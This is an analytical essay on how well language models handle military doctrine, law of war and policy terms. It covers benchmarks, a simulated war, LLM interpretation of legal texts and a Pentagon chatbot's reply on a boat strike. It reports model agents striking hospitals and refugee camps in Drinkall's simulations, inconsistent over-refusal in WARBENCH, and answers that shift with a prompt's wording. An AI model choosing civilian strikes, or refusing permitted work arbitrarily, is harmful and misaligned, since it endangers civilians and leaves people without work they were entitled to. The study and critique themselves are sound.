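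Refusals were rare partly because reviewers had checked the questions to keep violence out of them, which isn't done for staff papers about real operations.

### A model trained on doctrine

A force that finds general models lacking can train one on its own publications. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) trained a model on US material, although they work in South Korea. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company, employs three of them and supplied 96 per cent of the funding.

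The researchers started from Qwen3-8B-Base, a Chinese model with eight billion parameters that anyone can download, and trained it in three stages. The first used about 107 million tokens of US doctrine, regulations and other official publications. The second used 255,000 questions and answers written by another model from those publications and from ten years of defence news, mixed with general examples. The third used pairs of good and flawed answers to train the model to favour the good ones. The flawed answers were fluent but incomplete, too general, poorly supported or confused. All of this took roughly 166 hours on a single high-end chip, so cost is unlikely to stop anyone from repeating it.

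The test has 973 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and 2,638 questions that models answer in their own words. GPT-5 discarded faulty candidate questions. It also removed multiple-choice questions that were too easy or gave away the answer, for example by making one option much longer than the rest. A separate model rated the written answers.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Written answers, average rating out of 100 |
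|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.2% | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.1% | 62.8 |
| Salute-LLM (the trained model) | 86.0% | 64.5 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 72.3 |

Training on doctrine helped. Salute-LLM beat every other model of its size, as well as Qwen3-30B, which has nearly four times as many parameters. But GPT-5, a general commercial model, scored six points higher. A staff that can use a leading commercial model would therefore gain little from a small specialised one, unless it has to work offline or on a network the commercial model can't reach.

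If you combine the scores for separate tasks by number of questions, Salute-LLM got 92 per cent right on defence news but only 83 per cent on doctrine. This difference matters to staffs, but the averages don't show it. The model did worst on procedures and on the conditions, constraints and exceptions attached to a rule, at just under 81 per cent each. One training example of the second kind asks when an Army airfield may serve as a bad-weather alternate for foreign aircraft. The answer names the officer who must approve it and three offices to consult, and warns that permission to land doesn't replace diplomatic clearance to fly there. An answer of "yes, with approval" would leave out most of the rule.

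GPT-5's score is probably inflated because the model also screened the questions. It removed those whose official answer it marked as wrong, so it was likely to agree with the answers that remained. Five practitioners from a defence company then audited 400 questions and accepted all of them, but their rules allowed a question to fail one criterion, so one whose only fault was a factual error would have passed.

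A version of Qwen3-30B wrote the questions and their answers using the source passages. Without the passages, Qwen3-30B answered only 78 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. This supports using retrieval despite its faults, although it doesn't show exactly how much the passages help, because the screening had kept the harder questions.

The specialised training made Salute-LLM worse at following instructions. On a general test of this skill, it satisfied every instruction in 71 per cent of prompts, compared with 76 per cent for the standard Qwen3-8B. That could be a nuisance in staff work, where many formats are mandatory.

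### Tests that outsiders can't repeat

Park and colleagues also wanted to use existing military exams, but couldn't get them in usable form. MilBench, the Army Futures Command's test of Army knowledge, came out of work on TRACLM, a model trained on Army doctrine. MilBench's developers keep the questions private and don't plan to publish a ranking. JointStaffBench tests knowledge of the US Joint Staff, and only eligible government or allied personnel can obtain the full version.

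Keeping exam questions secret makes sense because questions published on the web can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well by recalling the answers. But outsiders who can't see the questions have to take the scores on trust. They can't check, for example, whether the right answer is usually the longest.

The developers of EdgeRunner 20B, a model meant to run on local equipment, claim "military task parity with GPT-5" in their paper's title. That seems ambitious given Salute-LLM's six-point deficit, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. EdgeRunner 20B is more than twice as large as Salute-LLM, and its developers trained it for particular military tasks. A small model can sometimes match a larger one on a narrow task while knowing much less overall.

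*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* claims that its main model checked material against doctrine more accurately than human experts did, in 12 minutes instead of 240, and that the model's strategic plans beat human ones 62 per cent of the time. The paper's other numbers make these results hard to believe. For example, it puts its 336 doctrine publications at 520 million tokens, while Park and colleagues got only 126 million from 8,119 official documents.

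The paper also reports that training processed 2.048 trillion tokens, which would require more than a thousand passes through its two-billion-token collection. Groups of 47 senior strategists set the requirements, annotated the training plans and scored the results. If the same 47 people did all three, they were scoring a model they had helped train. Staffs shouldn't rely on any of the paper's figures until someone else has tested the model.

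### Knowing a rule and acting on it

Exam questions point the model towards the relevant rule. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, instead had models choose targets in a simulated war. This isn't staff writing, but it shows whether a model that can state a rule will also follow it.

In each simulation, six agents run by the same model played anonymous countries in an aerial crisis. The agents received descriptions of every country and a summary of recent events. On each of 14 turns, they wrote out their private reasoning and chose up to three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen were military strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, and civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. The other 15 included messages, cyber operations and steps to calm the crisis. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models,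 split equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

All three models hit civilian sites: Gemini 2.5 in 16.7 per cent of simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7 per cent. These rates varied little by region. For each model, the expected civilian harm per strike on a civilian or dual-use site was higher late in the simulation than early on.

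GPT-4o shared first place in the exam by Johns and colleagues, which includes the rule against excessive civilian harm, but in the simulation it struck civilian sites in about one war out of three. Ignorance of the law probably doesn't explain this, because even much weaker models can identify a hospital as protected. The simulation required the model to recall the law while working on another task.

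The breach rates make strikes on civilian sites sound more common than they were among the models' individual choices. If each agent used all three actions every turn, a simulation contained 252 choices, and random picks from the menu would have produced about 42 such strikes. GPT-4o averaged 1.5 per simulation and Llama 3.1 averaged 3.5, so the models avoided these strikes most of the time. Simulations that had one civilian strike usually had more. Gemini 2.5 chose 27 civilian strikes, all in five of its 30 simulations.

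Drinkall acknowledges that the menu of actions may have encouraged aggression, since half the options were strikes. The agents also played roles such as a "revisionist" state, and a model may order an atrocity because it fits the role. All three models are now old, so the study can't establish how often a current one would do the same, but it does show that a high exam score is poor evidence of lawful conduct.

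In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 136 real engagements since 1945 into anonymous scenarios and had nine newer models recommend a course of action. Military law experts wrote checklists for judging whether each recommendation respected the law of war.

| Models | Legally compliant decisions | Refused scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
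| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| Three large open models | 75.6–82.2% | 2.9–5.1% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31.0–38.5% | 0.7–1.5% |

The models that most often named the relevant legal limit also complied most often. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to notice a rule rather than from noticing and ignoring it. When five of the models reasoned at length before answering, their compliance rose by 3.8 points on average. As a simple safeguard, the researchers suggest having the model list three critical legal limits before it recommends anything.

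The small models did even worse after compression, which reduces the precision of a model's internal numbers to save memory. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31 per cent to 7.5 per cent. A staff that wants to run a model on a laptop in the field should test the compressed version it will use.

Refusals followed no sensible legal pattern. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario from the former Soviet Union, where the violence and the legal problems were much the same.

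These figures are less precise than they look. Three of the nine models also served as the judges, so they scored their own answers as well as the other models'. In a check on 27 cases, these three agreed with human experts between 85 and 93 per cent of the time, so the gap of 3.5 points between the top two models could easily come from judging errors. The paper also dates all its tests to January and February 2026, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.4 Pro until 5 March. The large gap between the commercial models and the small ones is probably real, but I wouldn't choose a vendor from this table.

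In ordinary staff work, drafting and legal checking are best treated as separate requests. A model that writes a plan for guarding a checkpoint may leave out the rule on searching civilians, even though it could state that rule if asked. A staff officer can ask, in a second request, which rules apply to the draft and whether it follows them. The second answer may also be wrong, but the model has at least been asked about the law.

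### What 95 per cent means for a staff

Suppose a headquarters asks a model 200 questions about rules in a month, and the model is right 95 per cent of the time. On average, it will give 10 wrong answers. If the errors are independent, the number will usually fall between 4 and 16, and the chance of a month without any is about 1 in 28,000. An order that depends on 20 such answers has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one error.

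The same calculation for some of the published scores gives a wide range.

| Exam and model | Score | Expected errors in 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR 2025, GPT-4o | 95.4% | 9 |
| SALUTE, GPT-5 | 92.2% | 16 |
| SALUTE, Salute-LLM | 86.0% | 28 |
| SALUTE, Salute-LLM, doctrine questions only | 83.0% | 34 |
| ARMOR 2025, Mistral 7B | 81.1% | 38 |

In practice the errors won't be independent. A model that gets one rule on detainees wrong will probably give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about it. A headquarters that runs a detention facility might therefore see dozens of errors, while another sees none for months. The average also gives a wrong answer about a form the same weight as a wrong answer about when soldiers may shoot.

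Real questions are harder than multiple-choice exam questions, most obviously because they come without options. When an officer asks, "Can we hold this man overnight?", the model has to produce the answer and its conditions rather than just recognise them.

The exam also leaves out a large part of staff work, because Johns and colleagues based each question on a single source to avoid disputes over which authority applies. On a real staff, settling that is often the main task. The law of war may allow a search that the rules of engagement allow only with a brigade commander's approval, and yesterday's order may have withdrawn that approval. The order won't be in any model's training data, and classified rules of engagement shouldn't be either.

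Both research teams also screened out unclear questions. Johns and colleagues dropped items on which their human reviewers disagreed. Park and colleagues had GPT-5 score their 8,163 candidate written-answer questions, partly on clarity, and kept only about a third. This is sound practice because exam questions need agreed answers. But staff officers consult a judge advocate when a question is unclear, so the exams leave out much of the work where a mistake is most likely.

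Exam questions also state the facts. One question from Johns and colleagues says that a unit has identified hostile intent, then asks how much force the unit may use in self-defence. Soldiers at a real checkpoint first have to decide whether the driver of a car that isn't slowing down has hostile intent or the car has faulty brakes. Models handle uncertain facts badly. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the tactical details in their scenarios with conflicting reports, Claude Opus 4.6's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction.

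The staff has some advantages, since it can give the model the current documents, ask follow-up questions and use a stronger model than most of those in the exams. The real error rate could therefore be lower or higher than 5 per cent, and it will vary with the subject.

A staff can get a more useful estimate from its own files. It could take 100 questions that its lawyers and policy officers have already answered and give them to the model in their original wording, with only the documents those officers had. The test would be much fairer if it included the questions that took the lawyers a week. The estimate would still be rough, because 95 right answers out of 100 are consistent with a true accuracy of about 89 to 98 per cent.

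## Can a model say what a legal or policy term means?

Examiners can mark a model's answer only if they agree on what the words in the question mean. Some important words in military law have more than one official meaning, and officials have not settled what some policy terms mean. A model will usually define all of them with the same confidence.

### One word, two tests

In the law of attack, proportionality means that a commander must call off an attack if the civilian harm he expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage he expects. This test does not limit the force he uses against the enemy, but proportionality in US self-defence rules does. As Johns and colleagues word the self-defence rule in an exam question, troops may exceed the means and intensity of the hostile act, but the nature, duration and scope of their response should not exceed what the situation requires.

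The desert case in this table comes from Gillette (2003), in *Proportionality in the Law of War*, and the other two are invented.

| Case | Test that applies | Sound answer | Answer from the wrong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company finds an enemy squad in empty desert and wants to use artillery | Attack | No civilians are at risk, so proportionality sets no limit | Artillery is more than the task requires, so use rifles |
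| An enemy mortar sits in a village, and the smallest bomb that would destroy it would probably kill 30 civilians | Attack | Thirty deaths may be excessive, so the commander may have to call off the attack | The bomb is no bigger than required, so go ahead |
| A man throws rocks at the gate of a base, with nobody else nearby | Self-defence | Guards may use only the force they need to stop him | No bystander is at risk, so any weapon will do |

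A model that merges the tests can therefore be too strict or too permissive. Its advice would draw the company into an avoidable gunfight in the desert, and could lead to unlawful deaths in the village or at the gate. If the mortar were firing at the unit, both tests would matter, because troops defending themselves must still avoid excessive harm to civilians.

People made this mistake long before chatbots existed. Gillette, a Marine major, complained that even some judge advocates thought proportionality limited the force a commander could use to win a battle. He blamed official texts, including the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, which applied one standard ("reasonable in intensity, duration, and magnitude") to both attack and self-defence. He wanted lawyers to call the self-defence rule "proportionate response" instead. More than 20 years later, Johns and colleagues still classify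 that rule under proportionality in their exam.

In 2005 the Joint Chiefs replaced the standing rules that Gillette had criticised, but the confusion has continued under the new version, which the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) lists as still current. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) blames imprecise definitions in those rules and other texts for the "dated and incomplete" grasp of self-defence that many soldiers, commanders and judge advocates take on deployment. Corn, in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, also argues that the rules have led people to conflate self-defence with the authority to attack. A model may conflate the two because its sources do, and checking its citation won't expose the error.

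*Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), a course packet, reprints the part of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* that lists other meanings of "proportionality." Besides attacks, the term applies to a state's decision to go to war, to reprisals, and to whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering. States have kept the word out of law of war treaties because it might suggest that a commander can make an exact comparison, so a keyword search of the treaties for "proportionality" will miss the rule on attacks.

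Staff can avoid much of this by leaving the word out of their questions. "Would the expected civilian deaths be excessive for this military advantage?" is harder to misunderstand than "Is this proportionate?"

### A phrase that officials left open

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" looks deliberately vague, because the requirement has to cover a ship's gun with seconds to stop a missile and a drone that may search for hours, and no single amount of human involvement suits both.

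The phrase can't mean that a person must approve every strike, because the directive also permits designs in the autonomous category. A model asked what the phrase means may well give that answer anyway. Requiring approval of every strike is often called having a human in the loop, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches it to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category.

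A model that polishes a paper might also replace the phrase with "meaningful human control", one of several rival terms that Just Security lists. Australia's coalition partners have three different policy formulas, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. An edit that looks stylistic could therefore misstate a country's policy.

The American phrase may soon appear in a law as well as in the directive. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The wording is nearly the same, but the directive's sentence covers how engineers design a weapon, while the bill covers what its users do. If an operator could intervene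 but never does, the weapon might satisfy the directive's sentence while its use breaches the bill. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the senators didn't spell out what the judgement would look like either.

The directive may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about any revision that would limit human judgement over the use of force. An answer about what the phrase means therefore needs to give a date as well as a source.

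A good answer would state what the text prohibits, what it leaves open, and which senior officials the directive puts in charge of reviewing a weapon. A crisp definition can do more harm, even though it looks more helpful, because if an action officer copies it into a contract, a supplier may build to a requirement that nobody with authority chose.

### Models as evidence of ordinary meaning

Some American judges and scholars would use models for the narrower question of how an ordinary speaker would understand a text. US courts often give weight to that reading. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during oral argument that the most useful method might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Judges more often rely on their own intuition and dictionaries, and occasionally on surveys or corpora (large searchable collections of text).

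Judge Kevin Newsom, who sits on a federal appeals court, has asked language models what disputed terms mean. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the court had to decide whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes his reasoning that models could offer "useful statistical predictions" about how ordinary people use words, because developers train them on text ranging from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. In *U.S. v. Deleon*, a case about threatening someone with a gun, he asked what "physically restrained" means. By then he was more modest, and described models as an aid alongside dictionaries. He wrote both opinions as concurrences, which are separate opinions that set no precedent.

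The law professors David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel made a similar case for contracts, under the name "generative interpretation". According to Purushothama and colleagues, the two argue that a model is cheap and doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, only harder to misuse than the alternatives. That standard is reasonable, because a judge with several dictionaries can pick the definition that supports the result they want.

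Purushothama and colleagues also describe a study by Martínez that is some of the best evidence for this side. Martínez used disputes from decided American cases to compare GPT-4 with laypeople, lawyers and judges. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78 per cent of the questions, and on 83 per cent of those where the majority was clear. Martínez concluded that models can track the public's reading at least as well as courts do. The comparison with judges matters because judges would otherwise decide the question.

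Critics reply that a huge training set doesn't make a model an expert on usage. A linguist can pull every sentence containing "landscaping" from a corpus and count the uses, and a colleague can repeat the count. Lee and Egbert argue that a model's answer is less transparent and harder to replicate. Purushothama and colleagues add that a model probably draws on what people have written about a word, in dictionaries and online arguments, rather than on how they use it.

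The critics also worry about "prompt shopping", in which a party rewords the question until the model gives a favorable answer. Choi used a model to write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that the answers varied considerably. But machine paraphrases sometimes change the substance of a question, so some of that variation may have been legitimate.

### Nine ways to ask the same question

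Purushothama and colleagues ran a more controlled test, using 138 short insurance disputes. In one, Steve's policy covers damage to his car and its accessories, and an accident breaks his GPS device. An earlier study had put the disputes to about 1,340 native English speakers in the United States and collected around 30 answers per dispute.

The researchers put every dispute to 15 models in nine wordings, keeping the facts and the policy the same. Some wordings differed only slightly, such as asking "no or yes?" instead of "yes or no?". Others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or to choose between A and B. The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to each possible answer as its next word.

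Each of the 15 models judged 138 disputes, and in nine of those 2,070 cases the model gave the same judgement in all nine wordings. The table shows that some of these models could barely do the task. R² measures how well a straight line based on a model's probabilities fits the share of people who answered "covered", where 1 is a perfect fit. "Tuned" means developers had trained the model to follow instructions.

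| Model | "Covered" answers to the plain yes-or-no question, out of 138 | Disputes where at least seven of nine wordings agreed | Best R² in any wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 125 | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B, tuned | 59 | 80 | 0.52 |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 0 | 93 | 0.20 |
| Llama 1B, tuned | 138 | 0 | 0.01 |

For comparison, most people answered "covered" in 84 of the disputes.

Six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 127 disputes, so their answers can't have depended much on the facts. A model that always replied "yes" or "A" would split five to four across the nine wordings, because those replies mean "covered" in five of them and "not covered" in four. The 1B Llama model split five to four in 129 disputes, which suggests it was doing roughly that.

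GPT-4 was much more consistent, departing from its own majority judgement in about 18 per cent of its replies. One of the wordings, which would confuse many people, was whether the model disagreed with the statement that John was not covered. The human participants hadn't answered the nine wordings, so the comparison doesn't show how consistent people would have been.

When the researchers left out the four wordings that caused the most trouble, the remaining answers still agreed fully in only 33 per cent of cases. For the tuned 70B Llama model, changing the statement from "John is covered" to "John is not covered" shifted the share of "covered" judgements by 46 percentage points. A lawyer who wanted a particular answer could exploit this by choosing the wording.

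GPT-4's probabilities predicted the human majority in 83 per cent of disputes, using the best cut-off, which the researchers had to find from the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61 per cent. The researchers think one error in six is far too many for a tool that judges might rely on.

Their 83 per cent is close to Martínez's result, so the two sides disagree mostly about what to compare the model with. If judges are wrong about the public's reading just as often, the model does no worse than they do. But a trial judge has to give reasons that a higher court can review, and neither party can keep asking the judge in private until the answer changes.

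GPT-4 also disagreed sharply with most people about a dispute in which a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". Only 17 per cent of people thought the policy covered her, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered". The researchers had added an instruction to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bath is an internal source. The people may have been thinking about whether paint is water. GPT-4's answer may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model, and a staff officer who asks about the wrong word in a rule could get a misleading answer in the same way.

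Most of the models were small or lightly trained because the researchers wanted to test Newsom's claim about training data without the improvements that developers add later. That was a fair test of his argument, but the results are weak evidence about the models on GenAI.mil. The disputes also all involved insurance, and the models may have seen some of them in training.

### Why military texts are different

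Even a perfect poll of ordinary speakers wouldn't settle what many military terms mean in law. Treaty law requires states to hold prisoners of war in premises "on land", and most people would say a ship isn't on land. But the *Law of War Manual* allows ships while a state prepares suitable camps ashore, if they offer prisoners the best living conditions. The reasoning is that the rule exists to protect prisoners, so a reading that leaves them worse off would defeat its purpose.

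Other terms have technical definitions. Gillette explains that a hotel, which most people would call a civilian building, becomes a "military objective" if the enemy houses and trains troops there. A model without the definition may use the everyday meaning instead, as with "sensitive item" in the lost-goggles example.

States also read the same treaty differently, or accept it on different terms. When the United States joined the protocol on incendiary weapons, it reserved the right to use such weapons against military targets among civilians if it judged that they would do less harm than the alternatives. A model that retrieves only the protocol will miss that reservation. If it retrieves only American guidance, it may apply the reservation to an ally that never made one.

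Suppose an ammunition store stands beside an enemy field hospital that holds 40 wounded soldiers. Nobody may target the hospital, but planners must decide whether the 40 count when they weigh the harm from attacking the store. Under the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, they generally don't. This is partly because Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, doesn't expressly mention them in its rule on excessive harm. Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual* disputes that position and suggests revisions. A lawyer from an allied force might count all 40. If a multinational staff asks a model for "the rule", the output may give one country's position without identifying the country.

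The meaning of self-defence also varies between forces. Gaston (2017) reports that most European states base the right on domestic law and define it more narrowly for their soldiers than the United States does for its troops. One investigator told her that the American approach was among the main causes of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012, while a British soldier said that the narrow approach put troops at much greater risk. A model can explain both of these serious concerns, but a soldier at a checkpoint has to follow his own force's rules.

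### A likely reading and an authoritative one

A model can estimate the most likely reading of a text from its training and the documents it has. That reading will often match the authoritative one, which binds a staff because an official with the power to decide has adopted it.

The Pentagon changed its reading of proportionality in December 2016, although neither the treaties nor ordinary English had changed. Earlier versions of the *Law of War Manual* had indicated that commanders needn't count civilians in or near a military target. The General Counsel's office removed those passages, and the revised text states that commanders "must consider" such civilians, as a critic of the earlier versions recounted on Just Security.

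A model trained on a wide range of legal writing from before the revision might have rejected the old position, because scholars had criticised it. It could have been right about the law but wrong about the department's view. After the revision, a model that relied on the old manual would also have been wrong about the department's view. The 2023 revision also added a subsection on checking that a target is a military objective, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 Law of War Manual Revision* (2023).

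The type of document also affects whether its terms are binding. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets for responsible AI. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office explains that the memo is "not a department instruction", though the department has signalled that staff should implement it. In a review she directed, four of 10 officials said the requirements for their AI projects weren't aligned with the tenets. A model could define all six tenets correctly and still mislead a programme manager by calling them mandatory.

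### Would a better model help?

Better models already seem less sensitive to wording. Purushothama and colleagues report that, in a follow-up study, Petersen and colleagues tested GPT-5 on similar disputes and found it relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering. Its answers still didn't match people's well. This could be a problem for a staff, because an officer who rewords a question three times and gets the same answer will naturally trust it more.

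Better models should also separate the two tests for proportionality when the question includes the facts. The strongest models already do well on exam questions about both. A good model could prompt the user to specify whether the unit is planning an attack or defending itself. But if a commander's order applies one standard to both attacks and self-defense, a model can only flag the problem. The commander or a higher authority has to correct the order, and until then the troops are bound by what it lawfully requires.

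A better model with the right documents should find most definitions, and it could set out national readings side by side. Models may take longer to improve at applying them to facts. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 on realistic cases about the right to water. The models scored around 50 to 57 per cent on structured reasoning tasks, and their answers varied between runs. On questions with fixed answers, they did worst at recognising that someone had breached an obligation. These results suggest that even recent models have trouble applying international law to facts. The scores don't carry over directly to the law of war, because this was a pilot study in human rights law and experts gave some of the questions middling marks for accuracy.

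Better models won't settle what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires, because officials haven't settled it. Models may get better at recognising that the phrase has no agreed meaning, which would be an improvement on inventing a definition. They could also list the possible interpretations and predict which one a reviewing official would prefer.

A model that correctly predicted the General Counsel's readings 99 times out of 100 would be very useful to an action officer, who could draft with fewer surprises and send counsel only the doubtful points. But when the prediction was wrong, the reading of the General Counsel's office would still bind the staff, even if the argument for the model's reading was stronger. If the office used a model to reach its own view, that reading would bind the staff because the office had adopted it, regardless of the quality of the model's reasoning.

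## Can a model stand in for a military lawyer?

Soon after GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, a Reddit user who appeared to work for the Pentagon posted a screenshot of what looked like a legal opinion from its chatbot. The user had posed as a commander who fires a missile at a boat he suspects of carrying drugs, sees two survivors clinging to the wreckage, and orders a second missile to kill them, and had asked whether any of this violated department policy. According to Wilkins, in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI*, the screenshot shows a reply that several of the commander's actions would violate both policy and the laws of armed conflict, with the order to kill the survivors described as "an unambiguously illegal order that a service member would be required to disobey".

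The question closely resembled a real case. On 2 September 2025, American forces hit a boat in the Caribbean in the first strike of a US campaign against alleged drug boats. About 40 minutes later, they killed the two men who had survived.

One anonymous screenshot is weak evidence because anybody can fake one. Straight Arrow News, which first noticed the post, then found a military source with access to the portal who reported getting a similar answer. The story depends on two unnamed people, but it is still easy to believe because the department's *Law of War Manual* contains the answer.

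### A question with its answer in the manual

The manual requires troops to refuse an order to violate the law of war if the order is clearly illegal or they know it is illegal. It says, for example, that "orders to fire upon the shipwrecked would be clearly illegal." Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* explains that subordinates don't have to screen orders for debatable points of law and may presume an order is lawful unless they know otherwise. Refusing an unlawful order is not an offence, because the military offences of disobedience cover only lawful orders. Obeying an unlawful order can be a crime, and a soldier can't rely on having followed orders if he knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

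The manual illustrates the duty with a case from 1921. The crew of a German submarine had sunk the *Llandovery Castle*, a Canadian hospital ship, and fired on survivors in the lifeboats. A German court convicted members of the crew and held that the rule against firing on survivors was so simple and widely known that orders were no excuse. A British court heard a similar case, the *Peleus* trial, in 1945. Its legal adviser conceded that no sailor can carry "a library of international law" or consult a professor on the spot, but he thought anyone could see that shooting helpless survivors was unlawful.

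The duty to refuse applies mainly to orders so plainly wrong that the sailor needs neither the library nor the professor, though a chatbot comes close to giving him both. The Reddit user asked about one of those orders. A correct reply shows that the model could match a scenario to a printed example, as the exams described earlier also suggest. It is poor evidence of how well the model would answer the harder questions that lead a commander to send for a lawyer.

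The reply may not have come from the manual. GenAI.mil drew on Google Search by default at launch, and news reports in the preceding days had quoted this sentence. Cebu Daily News' *US admiral ordered 2nd strike on alleged drug boat*, for example, quoted it alongside the White House's defence of the strike. A model that summarised such coverage would reach the same conclusion, so readers who took the reply as independent confirmation would be counting the journalists' argument twice.

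### The dispute over the real strike

The administration says its strikes are lawful. The White House said that Adm. Frank Bradley, who ordered the second strike, acted within his authority and the law, and Secretary Hegseth wrote that the "best military and civilian lawyers" had approved the campaign. The president has declared that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. If it is, the law of war applies, which permits much more killing than the law of peacetime policing.

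The detailed argument is in a classified opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. The Intercept (2025) reports that the opinion treats the drugs as lawful military targets because they earn money for the cartels. It also finds that the personnel involved are immune from prosecution, according to Reuters' *DOJ drafts legal opinion backing immunity for US troops* (2025). Civil rights groups, including the Center for Constitutional Rights and the ACLU, have sued for the opinion's release. A federal court in New York heard arguments on 24 June 2026, according to the Center's *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo* (2026). Three weeks later, the ACLU (2026) told the judge that testimony by the attorney general nominee confirmed that the opinion was the campaign's legal basis.

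Bradley reportedly told Congress that he wanted to destroy the floating part of the boat, which still seemed to hold cocaine, and that the survivors might have drifted to safety and gone back to trafficking. *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike* (Anderson and Orpett, 2025) identifies two exceptions in the law of war that this account seems to rely on, and rejects both.

A shipwrecked fighter loses protection if he goes on fighting. The two men had tried to right the wreck. That counts as a hostile act only if smuggling is itself an attack and they were still able to continue smuggling. Anderson and Orpett argue that Bradley's reasoning would leave nothing of the rule protecting shipwrecked fighters, because nearly any of them might in theory be rescued and return to the war.

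The second exception allows incidental harm to protected people when the target, in this case the drugs, is lawful. The harm still mustn't be excessive compared with the military advantage, and Anderson and Orpett doubt that destroying soaked cocaine on a wreck was worth two lives. The department's manual generally leaves wounded enemy soldiers out of that comparison, so a lawyer would also have to decide whether it leaves out shipwrecked men accused of smuggling.

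The lawyers writing in Just Security also think the second strike was clearly unlawful, but for another reason. They argue that no armed conflict exists, so the law of war never applied and the killings breached human rights law and the federal murder statute. They discuss the law of war only to show that the orders would have been illegal under it too. If they are right, the chatbot's conclusion was sound but rested partly on the wrong body of law.

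Cox, a former Army lawyer, argues in Stars and Stripes that troops have a duty to take part in the campaign. He writes that the president decides whether the country is in an armed conflict, and that service members who refuse to join because they disagree risk a court-martial. In his view, they are responsible only for how they fight. This argument doesn't justify the second strike, because the rule on the shipwrecked governs how troops fight. But it does show a danger in relying on the chatbot's answer, which reportedly condemned several of the commander's actions and not just the last one. A pilot who took that as grounds to refuse the whole campaign could face a court-martial.

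No official body has publicly settled whether the US strikes on alleged drug boats are legal. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of whether commanders followed the targeting process, but it does not cover the strikes' legality, according to an Associated Press story relayed in Attack of the Fanboy's *US military struck alleged drug boat in the eastern Pacific*.

### What the question left out

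The Reddit user's question was three or four sentences long, and a model normally takes the user's facts as given. This table compares those facts with the ones Anderson and Orpett report.

| Point | In the question | In accounts of the real strike | Why a lawyer would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of the second missile | To kill the survivors | To destroy a floating wreck and its cargo, by Bradley's account | Attacking helpless people is banned outright, while attacking an object raises the issue of incidental harm |
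| What the survivors were doing | Clinging to wreckage | Trying to right it, and apparently signalling to an aircraft | It could count as a hostile act, a surrender or a call for help |
| Means of calling for help | Not mentioned | No sign of communications equipment | Whether anyone was likely to collect the men or the drugs |
| Other ways to stop the drugs | Not mentioned | The secretary of state had said that interception was possible | Whether the strike gained anything that a boarding party could not |
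| Existence of an armed conflict | Not mentioned | The president says yes, and many lawyers say no | Which body of law applies |

In the first row, which matters most, the user wrote that the missile was meant "to blow up the survivors", and so settled in advance the point on which Bradley's defence depends. The model's answer was right and easy on those facts, but it isn't a finding about the real strike, although commentators treated it as one. Wilkins called the Pentagon's chatbot a machine built to follow the military's own rules, which overstates the legal purpose of a general commercial model.

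The chatbot's reply also has no authority. Within the executive branch, the Justice Department's opinion prevails over it, even if most outside scholars would agree with the reply. And if the model was a commercial one on an unclassified portal, its answer could not have reflected an opinion that the government was keeping secret.

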